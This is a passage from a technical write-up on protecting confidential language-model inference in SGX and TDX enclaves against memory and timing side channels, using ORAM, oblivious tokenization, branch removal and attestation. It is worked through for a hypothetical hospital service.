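The simplest data-oblivious lookup reads the whole table. Suppose a table has four rows containing 20, 35, 50 and 10, and the secret row number is 3. An ordinary program reads only the third row. A data-oblivious program reads all four, compares each row's number with 3 to get 0, 0, 1 and 0, and adds up the products:

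(0 × 20) + (0 × 35) + (1 × 50) + (0 × 10) = 50

The program reads the same addresses and runs the same instructions whatever the secret number is, so page faults, cache timing and single-stepping reveal nothing about it. The comparison must also avoid branches, because a branch would show which row matched.

The scan reads more data as the table grows. For the 1,024 medicines in the earlier example, the program reads 16 kilobytes instead of 16 bytes, which no user would notice. Llama 3 8B's embedding table has 128,256 rows of 8,192 bytes, so each lookup would read about 1.05 gigabytes. During decode, the model already reads about 15 gigabytes of other weights per token, so the scan would add about 7% to the data it reads.

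### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides a lookup without reading the whole table. It reads a small part and keeps moving the entries, so the choice of part looks random. A common design stores the entries in a tree. For the 1,024 medicines, it works like this:

1. The program sets up a binary tree with 11 levels and 1,024 leaves, and gives each node room for four entries. It assigns every medicine to a random leaf and stores the entry somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf.
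2. To look up medicine 617, it finds the assigned leaf and reads all 11 nodes on the path, which hold up to 44 entries.
3. It assigns medicine 617 to a new random leaf and writes the path back with the entries rearranged. Entries that do not fit go into a small holding area called the stash.

If the next prompt also mentions medicine 617, the program reads a new random path. The host can count the lookups but cannot tell whether two of them are for the same medicine. Doubling the size of the table adds only one level to the tree, but it doubles the work of a full scan. However, the list that assigns medicines to leaves is another table with a secret index, so the program has to scan it or store it in a smaller ORAM.

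Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, compared these methods on a third-generation Xeon server with 64 gigabytes of enclave memory. They first used cache timing to identify which row an enclave read from a small embedding table of the kind used in recommendation systems, so the leak itself exists on Scalable SGX. They then ran GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 256-token prompts:

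| Embedding method | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Full scan | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

The full scan made decode 53% slower, although GPT-2 medium's table holds only about 15% of its weights. The 7% estimate for Llama 3 8B is therefore probably too low. Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM both use trees, but Circuit ORAM needs much less work to rearrange the entries without revealing where they go. Circuit ORAM slowed decode by only 4%, but it slowed prefill by 37% because it has to process the prompt's tokens one after another.

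Deep hash embedding avoids the lookup altogether. It puts the token's number through many formulas of this form, each with its own constants:

((a × number + b) mod p) mod m

It scales the results to between −1 and 1 and feeds them to a small neural network, which computes the embedding with the same memory accesses for every token. The method added 3% to the time to first token and 5% to the time for each later token. But Umar and colleagues had to retrain the whole model to use it, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14.6 to 15.0. Only a model's owner is likely to accept the retraining, whereas an operator can put Circuit ORAM around an existing embedding table.

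### Oblivious tokenization

Protecting the embedding table does not help if the tokenizer has already leaked the prompt. The user's device can tokenize the prompt instead, as Umar and colleagues assume, and convert the answer back into text. The device then needs the vocabulary of every model it might use.

For services that tokenize on the server, Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in an oblivious map, which finds entries by their text without revealing which entry it found. On a desktop Core i9 processor without a TEE, each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long as an ordinary one. Each lookup still took only microseconds, so they expect running the model to take most of the time for short prompts.

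The map needs fixed-length keys, and shorter keys make it faster but exclude long tokens. A limit of 32 bytes excluded 3,976 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. Hornetz and colleagues also considered using a secret random formula to arrange an ordinary table. This would block their own attack unless the attacker recovered the secret, but other attacks might not need to know the arrangement.

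Long prompts are harder because a tokenizer makes roughly 15 to 20 lookups per token. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Circuit ORAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and the average wait for the first token 3.1 times as long.

OTRO uses an older design, square-root ORAM, which stores the table in a secret random order. Each lookup reads one position and copies the entry to the stash. If the entry is already in the stash, OTRO takes it from there and reads an unused dummy position, so it never reads the same position twice. After a fixed number of lookups, it has to reshuffle the whole table. The tokenizer was 3.6 times slower than normal without these reshuffles and 114 times slower with them.

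A vocabulary does not change while the service runs, so OTRO can keep several copies in different orders and reshuffle some while others are used for lookups. It uses 26 to 40 copies, which take 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory. It also splits each prompt into chunks and tokenizes one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one.

For three of the four models tested, the first token of the answer to a 100,000-word prompt arrived 2–4% sooner with OTRO than with the ordinary tokenizer. For 2,000-word prompts, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long, though the total was only about 260 milliseconds. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, was 1.4 to 1.9 times slower even on long prompts, because the GPU processed them faster than OTRO could reshuffle its copies. Protecting detokenization with Circuit ORAM changed the time between tokens by less than 1%.

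A service that runs its models in SGX could not hide the delay behind GPU work in this way, but it may not need to. If prefill takes ten times as long on the CPU as on the H100, and Circuit ORAM adds the same number of seconds in both cases, the wait for the first token would grow by about 21% instead of 210%. This is a rough calculation, and nobody has measured an oblivious tokenizer in SGX.

The length of the prompt remains visible. Lee and colleagues considered an attacker who has 20,000 chat prompts and knows that the victim's is among them. The prompt's length in bytes would narrow these to about 47 equally likely candidates on average. Counting the lookups as well would narrow them to about three, but OTRO can add dummy lookups, which removed nearly all of this extra leak. A new discharge letter is not in any such collection, so its length alone would reveal much less.

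OTRO also does not protect the small working area where the tokenizer joins the pieces of each word. According to Lee and colleagues, an attacker can learn at most each word's length and number of tokens from this area, which they treat as already known from the prompt's length. But the prompt's total length does not give the sequence of word lengths, which could help an attacker recognise standard phrases or test a list of patients' names against the prompt.

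### Removing branches

Privado, which Grover and colleagues built after their attack on image classifiers, removes branches that depend on the input. Its version of ReLU, the function that leaked in that attack, writes a result for every number instead of only for negative ones. It uses a conditional move, an instruction that picks one of two values already in the processor's registers, so memory accesses are the same for positive and negative numbers.

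Privado finds input-dependent branches automatically by tracing how the input flows through the source code. Across 11 image networks, its average overhead was 17.18%. The search can miss branches, for example in hand-written machine code, so Grover and colleagues also compared memory traces from several inputs. They did not address timing leaks.

Privado would suit the hospital's router if the router is a small classifier. It would not protect a tokenizer or an embedding table, because it changes branches but leaves lookups with a secret index as they are. Grover and colleagues found no such lookups in the networks they studied.

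A language model also has to find the most probable next token, and an ordinary search may branch each time it finds a better candidate. Umar and colleagues scanned all the candidates with conditional moves instead, which added less than 0.4% to the total generation time.

### Computing with every weight

A server can close the leak from skipped neurons by reading every neuron's weights, even when the neuron's output is zero. With this dense computation, the page accesses no longer depend on the text.

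The server then loses the speedup from skipping, which Jo and colleagues put at up to twofold. Secretly shuffling the weights when the server starts adds less overhead, but the order stays fixed between requests, so a host that can send its own prompts could work out which page belongs to which neuron. Oblivious RAM would hide the accesses properly, with more overhead.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the same fix means running every expert for every token. In Mixtral 8x7B, running all eight experts instead of two would quadruple the expert computation. Service operators who are worried about the host would do better to choose a model without experts.

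Code with uniform memory accesses can still vary in timing. Cammarota, Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues (2025) found a timing channel called GATEBLEED in AMX, the matrix unit of recent Xeon processors. The channel, which data-oblivious lookups do not address, arises because the processor cuts power to the unit to stay within its operating limits.

### AEX-Notify and hyper-threading

Developers may overlook a branch or a lookup, so making the host's measurements less precise is still worthwhile. AEX-Notify does this by making single-stepping unreliable. When Constable and colleagues tried to single-step a protected enclave, they hit the intended instruction in about 4% of attempts, or 22% when they crowded one of the caches. SGX-Step's original success rate was over 97%.

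The protective code runs only after an interruption, so an enclave that the host seldom interrupts should lose little time. Developers must enable it, and the host's operating system must support it. Linux added that support in version 6.2, according to Phoronix's *Intel SGX Async Exit Notification "AEX Notify" Lands In Linux 6.2*.

AEX-Notify does not hide page faults, which are enough to reveal which rows of an unprotected embedding table an enclave reads. Dutly and colleagues describe an extension, TLBlur, that loads the address translations for an enclave's most recently used pages whenever the enclave resumes. The host then sees a blurred sequence of pages instead of the exact one.

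AEX-Notify also slows the interrupt-counting attacks that it doesn't stop. Using the version of the attack that averages many runs, Dutly and colleagues needed eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts to recover a six-letter secret, compared with under a second and 73 interrupts without AEX-Notify.

Turning off hyper-threading makes these attacks harder and stops other threads from using the core's first-level cache while the enclave runs, but information can still leak through page faults and the last-level cache. The hospital's client can check the setting through attestation. The setting applies to the whole machine and, by the estimate cited earlier, could reduce its speed by about 23%.

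### Barriers, microcode and outdated machines

Compiler barriers against Load Value Injection keep out an attacker's false values, but they do not hide which addresses the program reads. They slow programs by a factor of 2 to 19, and servers with Scalable SGX probably don't need them. A language-model service can therefore leave them out if it runs only on those servers.

Current microcode fixes the known transient execution flaws, which data-oblivious code does not address. A malicious host has no reason to install microcode updates, so they protect the hospital only if its client rejects attestation quotes from outdated machines. The client should also check quotes against Intel's early reference data.

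A strict client may have no server to use for weeks after a disclosure, while manufacturers prepare BIOS updates. The hospital would need another way to draft its letters during that time.

### Site controls and known machines

An interposer on the memory bus can defeat all the measures described so far. Data-oblivious code keeps the addresses on the bus from revealing the token, but it may still write the selected embedding to the same address each time. If that data leaves the caches, the same token produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to tokens.

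The provider can make it harder to install an interposer by locking its racks, inspecting new servers, and keeping people with administrator accounts away from the hardware. The hospital's client also needs a list of the provider's processors so that it can reject a quote from any other processor, including one signed with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere. The provider has to update the list whenever it replaces a processor, and the hospital has to trust the provider to keep it accurate.

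### One service and three attackers

Suppose the hospital's service has a router and two models adapted from Llama 3 8B, one for clinical letters and one for medication. Each of the three runs in its own enclave on a fifth-generation Xeon server with 512 gigabytes of enclave memory. The hospital's client attests every enclave and accepts only listed, fully patched machines with hyper-threading off.

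Both models use the same public vocabulary, so the client tokenizes each prompt once and the service needs no oblivious tokenizer. Circuit ORAM protects the embedding tables, conditional moves protect the router and the choice of each next token, and the models use all their weights. Each tenant has a separate KV cache. The enclaves use AEX-Notify and pad messages to hide their exact size.

The host can still see which model becomes busy. To hide that, the service can run both models on every prompt, pad both answers to the same length, and select one with the same arithmetic as in the four-row table. This doubles the computation, so it probably adds more overhead than all the other code changes combined, and it hides at most one bit of information. The hospital might still want it if using the medication model hints at a patient's condition.

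| Attacker | Defences that apply | What the attacker may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Enclave access checks, current microcode, separate KV caches, data-oblivious code | How busy the service is, and other users' prompts if a model server has an exploitable bug |
| Malicious host | The same access checks, microcode and code changes, plus AEX-Notify, hyper-threading off, refusal of outdated machines, padding, and running both models | When the hospital uses the service, roughly how long its prompts and answers are, and the text itself through an undisclosed flaw or an overlooked lookup |
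| Operator with hardware access | Site controls, if somebody else enforces them, and the list of known machines | Potentially every prompt and answer, and the models' weights |

The entries are inferences from separate experiments, because nobody has tested this combination. The co-tenant is most likely to succeed through a bug in the enclave's code, since each model's enclave holds several users' data and none of these measures fixes faulty code. The client could pad every prompt to 4,096 tokens so that the host learns less about length, but short prompts would then take as long to process as the longest.

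The list of known machines does not stop an operator who extracts the key from a listed server and uses it to forge quotes. A hospital that considers this a realistic threat would have to run the models on its own machines.
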